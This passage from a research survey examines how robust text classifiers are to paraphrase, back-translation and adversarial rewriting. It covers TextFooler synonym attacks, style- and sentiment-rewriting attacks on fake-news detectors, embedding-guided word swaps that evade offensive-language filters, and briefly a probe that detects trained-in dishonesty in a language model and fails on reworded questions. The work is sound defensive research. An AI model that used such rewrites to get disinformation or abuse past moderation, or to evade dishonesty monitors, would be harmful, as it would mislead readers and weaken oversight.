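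Suppose a true and a false report of the same summit mention the same two presidents and the same city. The names will probably survive any reasonable paraphrase, but they can't help a fake-news detector tell which report is false. They would be very useful to a program that matches reports of one event across languages, because matching depends only on what the reports are about.

A book title can be a useful feature for a classifier and still change in back-translation. For a program that collects reviews of *The Catcher in the Rye*, the title alone is almost enough to label a text. But the Italian edition is called *Il Giovane Holden*, and a translation system that doesn't match the two titles may translate the Italian one literally, as "The Young Holden", on the way back to English.

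### How often translation preserves names

The most precise measurements concern strings that a translator should copy unchanged. In *Do Not Change Me*, Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025) tested eight translation systems on 36,000 sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian. Each sentence contained one item, drawn from nine categories that included web addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and emojis. A system succeeded only if it copied the item exactly.

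The language model EuroLLM preserved 95.9% of the items on average, Google Translate 93.3%, and the open OPUS models only 45.7%. Emojis account for part of the gap between systems. NLLB, which covers 200 languages, averaged 78.4% over all nine categories but about 87.5% without emojis. Even Google Translate altered 14% of the email addresses and 11% of the web addresses, which matters for phishing filters that look up links and senders.

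These are rates for translation in one direction. Multiplying the rate from English by the rate back into English gives a rough estimate for a round trip:

| System | Via German | Via Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 93% | 94% |
| Google Translate | 88% | 95% |
| NLLB | 64% | 70% |
| OPUS | 56% | 7% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that errors in the two translation steps are independent. Items that survive the first step are probably easier than average, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Either way, for the two best systems, the choice of language matters far less than the choice of system, while OPUS nearly always fails via Ukrainian.

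Names of people, places and works are harder to score, because the correct translation may differ from the original. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in translating such names from English into ten languages. The organizers chose names that differ a lot between languages, such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, and put them in short, simple questions. The best system that identified the names itself translated 77.1% of them correctly, and the best system given the correct Wikidata entry for each name translated 89.1%. A Gemini model without special training or examples translated 33.6%. An earlier paper that tested the same kind of names, *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024), found that GPT-4 translated 25.3% correctly on average, but 35.2% in Spanish and 5.4% in Thai.

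These figures would be much higher for ordinary names, and they don't measure how often names survive back-translation. If a system wrongly translates *The Catcher in the Rye* into Italian word for word, the original title may still return when the text is translated back, whereas the correct *Il Giovane Holden* may not become *The Catcher in the Rye* again.

Two systems in the competition scored 91.8 and 91.7 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, but one got 77.1% of the names right and the other 45.3%. An experimenter who checks back-translated texts only with a general similarity score could therefore miss most of the damage to names.

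Systems sometimes change names deliberately to suit the target language. In tests of this for *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 model replaced "Kevin" with "Carlos". The result reads naturally and still contains a man's first name, but a classifier that relies on exact names can no longer use "Kevin" as evidence.

### Names under paraphrase

Measurements of how often paraphrasing preserves names are hard to find, partly because developers who generate paraphrases as training or test data often force the names to survive. *PANER* (2025), a project on training named-entity recognizers, instructed a language model not to change any tagged name. *Neural Machine Translation For Paraphrase Generation* (2020) replaced names with placeholders before paraphrasing and discarded any output whose placeholders differed in number or type. These precautions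 suggest that paraphrasers do alter names, but the finished datasets can't show how often.

*A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* (2023) reports that the commercial paraphraser Quillbot sometimes changed names, for example from "United States" to "U.S." The experimenters discarded sentences whose names they couldn't match automatically. A test set built this way will make names look more stable than they are in unfiltered paraphrases.

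Abbreviating a name can also make it ambiguous. A paraphrase generated for *BENGAL* (2017), a benchmark for recognizing and linking names, shortened "Edmund Pettus Bridge" to "Pettus", which a recognizer could easily take for a person. Recognizers also make mistakes on unaltered names. According to *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), GPT models classified the surname "Adomite" as a substance. Since recognizers use the surrounding words, a paraphrase might change the type they assign to a name even if it leaves the name unchanged.

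Faithful paraphrases should keep most names, though this expectation is based on how paraphrase works rather than on measurements. We can expect it less of repeated mentions, which a writer can easily replace with pronouns.

### Swapping one company for another

One way to test whether a classifier relies on irrelevant names is to replace them with other names of the same type. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, did this with a BERT model trained to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. They took 218 test pairs in which both sentences mentioned an organization and replaced it with names from the Fortune 500 list of large American companies, trying 50 random choices for each pair. Changing Facebook to Microsoft in both sentences, for example, does not change the correct answer.

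| Organization names | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 |
| Random replacements, on average | 85.5 |
| Worst replacement for each pair | 79.9 |
| Best replacement for each pair | 90.0 |

F1 differed by 10 points between the best and worst choices of names, but random replacements made almost no difference on average. At least one of the 50 names changed the model's answer on 29 of the 218 pairs (about 13%). The average is probably the better guide to the effect of names garbled by a translation system. The worst case matters less here than for other rewrites, because few attackers can change the company named in a message and still get what they want.

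Balasubramanian and colleagues couldn't explain why some names worked better than others. Names common in the training data had no clear advantage, and Facebook, which never appeared there, did better than Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30 pairs.

The effect also depended heavily on the task. When a similar model identified which expressions in a document refer to the same person, only 13% of its predictions stayed the same under every change of name. A model that answered questions about a passage lost 0.1 points of F1, but its test used 10 replacements per question instead of 50.

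### Names that change sides

In fake-news detection, names often are evidence for the label in the training data, but the connection may not last. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted how often news items on the Chinese platform Weibo were fake when they mentioned particular names:

| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | Fake | Items, 2018 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
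| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Beijing | 543 | 51% | 197 | 32% |

The naive Bayes weight from the first section shows how badly this can mislead a classifier. The training data contained 2,561 fake and 7,660 real items. If one fake item and 28 real ones mentioned Trump, his name gets a weight of log [(1/2,561) / (28/7,660)], or about −2.2, which is evidence that an item is real. The weight calculated from the 2018 items would be about +2.1. A detector trained on the older news would therefore move the score by 2.2 points in the wrong direction whenever the name appeared in a 2018 item.

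The name's stability under rewriting makes this problem worse, because a rewrite that keeps "Donald Trump" also keeps the misleading evidence. Replacing the name with "a politician" removes that evidence and could make the detector more accurate on the 2018 news. An experimenter who rewrote only the 2018 items might see accuracy rise and conclude that the detector was robust.

Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training two models together. One takes only the names in an item and gives a score r_E, and the other, the detector, takes the whole text and gives a score r_P. During training, the combined prediction is σ(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E), where σ turns a score into a probability. Because the names-only model already captures associations such as "Trump means real", the combined prediction improves less if the detector learns them too. After training, they drop the names-only model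 and use σ(r_P) as the prediction.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on five detectors, training on news up to 2017 and testing on news from 2018. The average of the F1 scores for real and fake news rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news. They think the gains were smaller on GossipCop because its articles are about five times as long and offer more evidence besides names. On ten months of data from a working detection system in 2021, one of the five detectors lost 0.8% of its accuracy, while the other four gained. The method also randomly deleted or masked words and names during training, so the names-only model may not account for all of the gains.

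### Removing names altogether

A simpler remedy is to hide the names before training and testing. In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021), a BERT model learned from news with the names deleted, replaced by their types, or, for people only, replaced by a position or occupation from Wikidata. With the last method, "Barack Obama" in a 2015 text and "Donald Trump" in a 2020 text both became "President of the United States". The table gives the accuracy for some of the training and test combinations:

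| Training data → test data | Names kept | Deleted | Types | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC → MultiFC | 0.681 | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
| Constraint → Constraint | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.967 |
| MultiFC 2012–15 → MultiFC 2016–18 | 0.639 | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.664 |
| MultiFC → Constraint | 0.530 | 0.664 | 0.680 | 0.689 |
| Celebrity → Constraint | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.568 | 0.724 |
| MultiFC → Celebrity | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.590 |

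MultiFC contains headlines checked by many fact-checking organizations, Constraint contains social media posts about COVID-19, and Celebrity contains entertainment news. When a model was trained and tested on the same collection, masking names lowered its score by at most 2.5 points in the rows shown. Masking helped most on Constraint, where a model trained on MultiFC with names had scored 0.530, little better than the 0.523 from always answering "real". But masking lowered the same model's score on Celebrity by 7 points, which is only 7 articles because the test set has 100.

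The time split within MultiFC is the best test of whether names go out of date, because the source stays the same. On that split, masking gained at most 2.5 points with the methods in the table. Murayama and colleagues gained 3.2 points by replacing people's names with their positions and deleting all other names. The much larger gains on Constraint must depend partly on the change of subject and source.

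González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, report a larger benefit. They replaced names with their types in three collections of COVID-19 posts, trained on one collection at a time and tested on the other two, where F1 rose by an average of 66%. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 0.40 to 0.66. They also removed web addresses, hashtags, user names and emoticons, so the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing names.

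Masking names lowers performance more when the task depends on particular names. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on question answering rather than text classification. Replacing names with placeholders lowered scores by 0.22 to 0.47 on a benchmark that requires combining information from several documents. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed the same or improved. Masking "Lionel Messi" would probably hurt a topic classifier that has to recognize football news more than it would hurt a fake-news detector.

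Masking may also have a drawback that none of these studies measured. Without names, a model has to rely on a text's other words and its style. Murayama and colleagues suggest that relying on style is an advantage, but paraphrase changes the other words and back-translation removes some of the style. Masking could therefore make a detector less accurate on reworded news while making it more accurate on later news.

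### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to isolate named-entity features under back-translation, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. Translation studies measure whether names survive but don't test a classifier, while fake-news studies test whether names help a classifier without rewriting the texts. The conclusion that entity features withstand back-translation well therefore rests on indirect evidence. It is most plausible when the names are common, the translation system is strong and the names are still relevant to the label.

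Zhu and colleagues trained a model on names alone, which is close to one part of the experiment. They show its predictions for two example stories but give no overall score.

A direct test would be to train three versions of the same classifier: one on the full text, one on only the names, and one on the text with the names masked. All three would classify the same original texts and the same stored back-translations. Names should be masked after translation, because a placeholder could change how the system translates the rest of the sentence. Removing the list of names from the classifier's input but leaving them in the text wouldn't be enough, since names also influence sentence embeddings, as *What is in a name?* (2025) describes.

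The results might look like this (the F1 scores are invented):

| Version | Original | Back-translated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Names only | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Names masked | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Here the names add 0.03 to the F1 score on the original texts but 0.09 after back-translation, so they make up for some of the other evidence that the translation removed. If the full and masked versions had both lost 0.10 in F1, the names might have survived just as well, but they wouldn't have made the full classifier more robust.

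A few additions would make the test easier to interpret. People could mark the names in a sample of the back-translations by hand, to separate names the translation lost from names the recognizer missed. A fourth version with the names deleted would show how much evidence remains in the placeholders, which still reveal the number and types of names. A fifth could delete the same number of ordinary words, to control for the effect of shortening the text.

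The experimenter should also repeat the test on news from a later year. If the names-only version scored 0.70 on the original texts from the training period and 0.45 on later ones, and back-translation changed neither score, its features would be robust to back-translation but much less useful for classifying later news.

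## Semantic representations

A semantic representation should give nearly the same numbers to texts with similar meanings, even if they share no words, as with "The bank will close" and "That lender is shutting down". A classifier that uses it should therefore give both sentences the same label, while one that counts words treats them as unrelated. In experiments this works for many ordinary paraphrases, but much less well when an attacker searches for wording that fools a particular classifier, or changes the tone of a text along with its words.

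### From word vectors to language models

Static word embeddings give every word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Training bases these vectors on which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Film" and "movie" get similar vectors, but so do "good" and "bad", even though their meanings are opposite. "Bank" has the same vector whether the text is about money or rivers. A classifier can add up the vectors of all the words in a text or pass them in order to a neural network. Convolutional networks detect patterns in short runs of words, and recurrent networks process a text one word at a time.

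Contextual encoders such as BERT compute each word's vector from the text around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in different sentences. Developers usually fine-tune such an encoder by continuing its training on texts labeled for their task, which changes the vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the encoder only to separate the labels and does not require the vectors of paraphrases to stay close together.

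Training a sentence embedding brings texts of similar meaning closer together, but later fine-tuning the encoder on labels may undo some of this.

Language models can also classify text. A developer asks the model whether an article is fake or real and takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. This requires no labeled examples, though developers can also use them to fine-tune the model.

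### The argument from closeness

Semantic representations should withstand paraphrase if paraphrases lie close to their originals in the embedding space and the classifier's score changes little over short distances. Under these conditions, a paraphrase gets the same label as its original, unless the original was already near the decision boundary.

Researchers usually measure the closeness of two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all vectors have length 1, a similarity of c corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2c), so a similarity of 0.95 is a distance of about 0.32.

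A linear classifier that uses embeddings computes the score s = w·e + b, where e is the text's embedding, w is the weights and b is the bias. If a paraphrase moves the embedding by d, the score changes by w·d, which can't exceed the length of w times the length of d. If w has length 10 and embeddings have length 1, a paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can change the score by at most 3.2. A text with a score of 4 would therefore keep its label, but one with a score of 2 may not.

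If the embedding has 768 numbers and the paraphrase moves it in a random direction, the score typically changes by about 3.2 / √768, or 0.1, which is far less than the maximum. The direction of the shift therefore matters much more than its length. An attacker who can query the classifier will look for rewrites that move the text towards the boundary. A change of tone can also move it that way, without any search, if the classifier has learned to use tone as evidence.

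### Closeness and meaning

Published similarity scores between texts and their paraphrases vary a good deal. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.95 between real news articles and ChatGPT's paraphrases of them. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) reports an average of 0.70 for one set of GPT-3.5 paraphrases of texts about 12 words long. Those paraphrases shared less than a fifth of their vocabulary with the originals, while back-translations by the commercial system DeepL in the same study kept about half of the original vocabulary. The two averages come from different texts and probably different encoders, so they don't show that ChatGPT paraphrased more faithfully.

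An average can also hide the texts that matter most. If nine paraphrases in ten had a similarity of 1 and the tenth had 0.5, the average would still be 0.95.

Texts with different meanings can lie close together too. Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023), in *SenTest*, fine-tuned two sentence encoders on four datasets and altered the test texts in several ways. In one version they replaced adjectives and adverbs with synonyms from a thesaurus, and in another they put all the words in random order. These are the results for MPNet, one of the encoders:

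| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, synonyms | Accuracy, shuffled | Similarity, synonyms | Similarity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by type (TREC) | 96.6% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Tweets by emotion | 93.3% | 78.7% | 81.8% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| BBC News by topic | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 85.5% | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Synonyms did almost no harm on three of the four datasets, which supports the argument from closeness. On the tweets, however, shuffled nonsense stayed closer to the originals than the versions with synonyms did. Chavan and colleagues do not explain this result. A likely reason is that adjectives such as "furious" often name the emotion in a tweet, and replacing them with thesaurus synonyms without regard to context can remove the main evidence for the label.

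Chavan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly detect n-grams. Shuffling breaks up nearly all n-grams longer than one word, so "keywords" would be more accurate. This is hardly a fault when classifying news by topic, because shuffling the words of a football report doesn't change its topic. The embeddings did contain information about word order, though the topic classifier had little need for it. A small neural network trained on the embeddings could detect whether a text had been shuffled, with about 90% accuracy on the questions and almost 100% on the news.

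### TextFooler and neighbors with different labels

The best-known evidence against the second premise is TextFooler, the word-swapping attack behind several results earlier in this report. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced it and tested it on three kinds of classifiers. The attack ranks the words of a text by how much they affect the classifier's score, then replaces them one after another with near-synonyms until the label changes. Each figure is based on 1,000 test texts:

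| Dataset | Average words | Convolutional | Recurrent | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| News by topic (AG's News) | 43 | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
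| Fake news | 885 | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

On the full-length film reviews, the attack reached this result against BERT by changing 6% of the words. The altered reviews had an average similarity of 0.86 to the originals, measured with a separate sentence encoder. Most reviews therefore had a very similar version that BERT mislabeled. Human raters in later studies rejected many of TextFooler's synonyms, so these figures overstate how often a faithful rewording succeeds. The fake-news figures cover attacks in both directions, and Jin and colleagues found it much harder to make fake articles look real than to make real articles look fake.

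Two further results suggest that such neighbors are rare and that ordinary paraphrases seldom produce them. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell to 68.3% on the short film reviews and 80.8% on the news topics, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the full attack. This test was still harsher than blind rewording, because the attack picked whichever synonym hurt the classifier most.

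The altered texts also rarely fooled other classifiers. BERT correctly labeled 88% of the film reviews that had fooled the recurrent network and 90% of those that had fooled the convolutional one, compared with 92% of ordinary reviews.

Transformers have largely replaced the two older kinds of network used in these experiments. But the BODEGA tests described earlier found that the much larger Gemma models of 2024 were not reliably more robust than BERT.

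Vector distance is also a poor guide to which word swaps keep the meaning. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) explains this using the geometry of static word vectors. One way to make a classifier more robust is to train it to keep its answer for any vector within a fixed distance of the original word's vector. But a word's synonyms don't lie evenly around it, so a small distance leaves some of them out, and a large one includes many points that correspond to no synonym.

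On film reviews, a recurrent network trained on a region defined by distance alone had an accuracy of 20.1% and 11.7% under two synonym attacks. When Dong and colleagues trained it instead on the smallest convex region containing the vectors of a word and its synonyms, accuracy under the same attacks rose to 79.0% and 77.1%.

### Offensive language and the choice of embedding

An attacker can also use an embedding to find replacement words, and the choice of embedding affects which words the attacker finds. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) studied this with tweets by comparing off-the-shelf Twitter word vectors with a version trained further on 8.5 million deleted tweets that existing classifiers had not flagged. They expected these tweets to contain the slang and unusual spellings people use to evade moderation.

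The first replacement that could evade a classifier was on average the 11th closest word to the offensive one in the off-the-shelf embedding, and the 3rd closest after the additional training. For example, "fake" became "phising", a misspelling of "phishing", and "vile" became "discusting". Many of the replacements were spelling variants, so the test measures more than robustness to synonyms.

In each test, one classifier guided the word swaps and the others then classified the altered tweets. The table shows the share of offensive tweets caught in one collection, OLID, averaged over the guiding classifiers:

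| Classifier | Original | Off-the-shelf embedding | Retrained embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61% | 39% | 35% |
| Vradivchev (BERT) | 69% | 32% | 32% |
| MIDAS (convolutional and recurrent) | 66% | 34% | 37% |
| Perspective (Google) | 68% | 39% | 41% |
| List of offensive words | 54% | 33% | 38% |

The retrained embedding made the attack slightly more effective against NULI and slightly less effective against three of the other classifiers. Its main advantage may be that readers can still understand the altered tweets. When Rusert and colleagues had people compare 50 of these tweets with the originals, participants judged that 62% had kept their full meaning and another 34% had kept part of it.

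When the attack used the retrained embedding, the simple word list caught more offensive tweets than either BERT classifier. The test left out harmless tweets, so it didn't measure false alarms and can't show that the word list is a better filter. The two BERT classifiers also performed differently, which Rusert and colleagues attribute to Vradivchev removing common words such as "the" before classification, leaving BERT with less context.

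On a second collection, SOLID, the four trained classifiers lost 43 to 54 percentage points, compared with 26 to 37 on the first, but they also started much higher, at 93% to 99%. They lost 40% to 54% of their detections on the first collection and 43% to 58% on the second, so the relative loss was nearly the same.

Offensiveness is an awkward label for this kind of test because it depends partly on word choice. Replacing an insult with a polite synonym may make the tweet harmless, in which case the classifier's new answer is correct.

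### When an encoder learns style

Fine-tuning can also weaken the argument that a classifier will withstand paraphrase because a text and its paraphrase have similar representations. If the fake articles in the training data are sensational and the real ones are sober, the encoder can learn to separate them by tone without learning anything about their claims.

The detectors that Su and colleagues tested had learned a similar shortcut. Their training data contained real news by people and fake news by both people and ChatGPT, so every machine-written article in it was fake. On one of two datasets, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model correctly labeled 81% of the real news written by people but only 24% of the real news that ChatGPT had paraphrased. These paraphrases belong to the set with an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, as measured by a separate encoder trained to reflect meaning, but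 they were apparently far from the originals in the detector's own embedding.

When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real news to the training data, accuracy on such articles rose from 24% to 91%. Accuracy on fake news by human writers also rose, from 78% to 84%. The encoder could evidently ignore the shortcut once it no longer helped on the training data.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested the effect of style directly, in work they first released in 2023. GPT-3.5 rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The table gives the F1 scores of seven of the 14 detectors before and after the rewrite:

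| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (SAFE) | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| BERT trained with back-translations (UDA) | 87.7 → 77.6 | 74.2 → 69.7 | 82.9 → 62.2 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, not fine-tuned | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
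| Llama 2 13B, not fine-tuned | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

PolitiFact and LUN contain political news, and GossipCop contains celebrity gossip. Most detectors' performance fell least on GossipCop, perhaps because real and fake celebrity news are more alike in style. Wu and colleagues attribute the large losses on LUN to the distinct styles of its publishers and of its three kinds of fake news (satire, hoaxes and propaganda). The convolutional network was the weakest fine-tuned detector on LUN's original articles, but it did better than BERT and RoBERTa on the rewritten ones.

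These losses are much larger than the 5.7% that BERT lost under plain paraphrase in Das and Dodge's study. At least part of the difference is due to the design of the later test, in which Wu and colleagues moved the articles in each class towards the style of the other. Somebody spreading false news would disguise only the fake articles, and F1 over both classes doesn't measure how well that would work.

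Wu and colleagues' remedy is SheepDog, a detector trained not to rely on style. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in a sober style and a sensational one, and training penalizes the detector for giving different answers to the original and the two rewrites. A second component teaches it to predict the reasons an article is false, such as missing sources. Nearly all the benefit came from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog's score on the altered LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, almost the same as plain RoBERTa's.

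SheepDog's robustness does not seem to depend on GPT-3.5 having written both these training versions and the attacked test articles. When Llama 2 wrote the training versions, the scores on the same test were still 80.8, 74.0 and 81.9. Training with back-translations helped BERT much less, presumably because back-translation rarely makes a tabloid story read like CNN.

### Rewriting the sentiment

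A detector that ignores a publisher's style can still depend on emotional tone. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model make real news more negative and fake news more positive, with instructions to change no facts. They used two of the same datasets:

| Detector | PolitiFact F1 | GossipCop F1 |
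|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, not fine-tuned | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

RoBERTa lost 16 points on GossipCop, compared with 3 points when Wu and colleagues changed the publisher's style. SheepDog lost about half as many points as RoBERTa or fewer, so its training against style also gave some protection here. The two language models lost the fewest points, but they started only slightly above the score of about 50 that random guessing would get on these balanced datasets.

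Some of the measured loss may come from rewrites that changed the facts. An expert compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites and found that all ten neutral versions kept the facts but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the model had altered quotations. The attack used negative versions of the real news. If a rewrite misquotes someone, a detector that labels it fake is arguably right.

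Fake news was hardest to detect when rewritten in a neutral tone. Before rewriting, Llama 3.1 recognized 22 of the 45 fake PolitiFact articles in the test set. It labeled 10 of those 22 as real after a neutral rewrite, compared with 4 after a positive one and 2 after a negative one. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that models associate a neutral tone with reputable news agencies.

Their remedy, AdSent, makes every article neutral before it reaches the detector, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, both in training and in use. On neutral test articles, AdSent scored 87.8 on PolitiFact and 78.3 on GossipCop, while SheepDog scored 83.0 and 39.6. AdSent's PolitiFact score was close to the 89.9 it reached on the original articles. AdSent also outscored SheepDog on the PolitiFact articles that imitate publishers' styles, by 84 to 88 against 80 to 82.

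The comparison favors AdSent because its detector is a much larger model than the RoBERTa model inside SheepDog and was trained on neutral rewrites like the test texts. A Llama model fine-tuned on the original articles would have been a fairer baseline. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so the gap there amounts to four articles.

SheepDog's sharp drop on GossipCop is too large to be chance, but it is odd because SheepDog labeled 93% of the neutral real articles as fake, while Tahmasebi and colleagues concluded from the Llama results that detectors tend to take neutral articles for real. The score comes from a single run, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone draws conclusions about SheepDog.

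### Translated texts

A classifier built on an English encoder can extract little information from a text in Swahili. Multilingual encoders such as XLM-RoBERTa learn from text in many languages with a single network and a single vocabulary of word pieces. Because the languages share the network's parameters and some names, numbers and words, words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors across languages. Some sentence encoders also train on pairs of translated sentences, which directly trains them to place a text near its translation. With a multilingual encoder, a developer can fine-tune a classifier on English examples and use it on other languages.

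The multilingual transformers in the smishing study lost little when Gemini mixed English with Swahili, but mixtures chosen to fool a model can do far more harm. Chavan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which mixed-language rewriting lowered XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.85% to 8.18% on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so the much lower accuracy suggests that the attack selected mixtures that fooled the model. The task is also more sensitive to wording than topic or spam classification, because a single word can change the answer.

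Multilingual encoders are least reliable for languages with little training data. The data contains few examples of how each word is used, and the encoder often splits words into short fragments that mean little on their own. There may also be few good translated pairs to train on. As a result, the embedding of a text in such a language can be far from that of its English translation.

Changing a text's language can shift its embedding enough to give it the wrong label, even if the classes remain well separated. Suppose, for illustration, that English phishing emails score 3 on average and legitimate ones −3, and that changing the language to Swahili lowers every score by 3.5. The phishing emails now average −0.5, so a filter with its threshold at zero misses most of them. AUROC would stay high because they still score well above the legitimate emails, and a new threshold set on a small sample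 of Swahili emails would solve most of the problem. Experimenters should therefore report AUROC for each language as well as accuracy.

As with back-translation, poor results can also come from the translation system, so experimenters should test the classifier on translations by people as well.

### How consistently language models label rewritten texts

Measurements of how consistently recent language models label paraphrased or back-translated content are hard to find. The closest are the counts that Tahmasebi and colleagues published of how often Llama 3.1 changed its answer about an article. Adding these up for the 1,584 GossipCop test articles gives:

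| Version | F1 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | |
| Positive | 52.3 | 32% |
| Negative | 54.3 | 40% |
| Neutral | 48.7 | 22% |

The negative rewrite left F1 almost unchanged, but Llama 3.1 changed its label for two in five articles. It labeled many more articles fake, so its new errors on real news canceled out its gains on fake news. The model always output its most probable label, so these changes aren't random variation between runs. Plain paraphrases would probably change fewer labels, since these rewrites deliberately altered the tone. Llama 3.1 was also barely better than guessing on this dataset, and low-confidence labels change easily.

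Research on multiple-choice questions shows the same gap between accuracy and consistency. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested nine models on original and paraphrased questions from two benchmarks, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than 2.4 points. The strongest model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 82.5% to 81.4% on one benchmark and from 56.7% to 54.3% on the other with the set of paraphrases that lowered accuracy more. Several of the other models were close to guessing, so their stable scores are weak evidence of robustness.

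*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted how many different answers each model gave to six wordings of the same question. Even the most consistent models changed their answer on some questions. High consistency often went with low accuracy; a model that always picked the first option, for example, would give the same answer to every wording but would usually be wrong.

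These benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, so their results may not apply to tasks such as detecting spam or hate speech. A direct test would need paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a way to produce these for questions, using a language model to discard any paraphrase it judges not to ask for exactly the same information as the original. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and paraphrases agreed with 92% to 98% of the model's judgments, depending on the dataset.

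As with the altered phishing emails, the test would also need the original wording of every text as a control. The same control matters for *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which describes a linear classifier that used a language model's internal activations to detect trained-in dishonesty. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the kind of questions it was trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 other questions that had been reworded.

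The apparent complete failure under paraphrase is more likely to have come from the change of questions than from the rewording. AUROC was almost the same whether the rewrite replaced single words, changed the sentence structure or went through back-translation. If rewording had caused the drop, the milder rewrites should have lowered AUROC less.

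## Token probabilities and style in detectors of machine-written text

Paraphrasing poses an unusual problem for detectors of machine-written text because the program that rewords a text is usually a language model or translation system with its own stylistic patterns. When such a program paraphrases a machine-written essay, it may remove the original model's patterns. But the result is still machine-written, and the paraphraser's patterns are new evidence of that. Whether paraphrasing helps the essay evade detection depends on which effect is larger for the features the detector uses.

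The paraphraser leaves the same habits in an essay by a person, so a detector that relies on them may flag human writing too.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors use the average log probability of a text's tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of that average. A perplexity of 30 means that the language model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured 200 texts with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of 30 for machine-written texts and 40 for human ones. The standard deviations were 12 and 19, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

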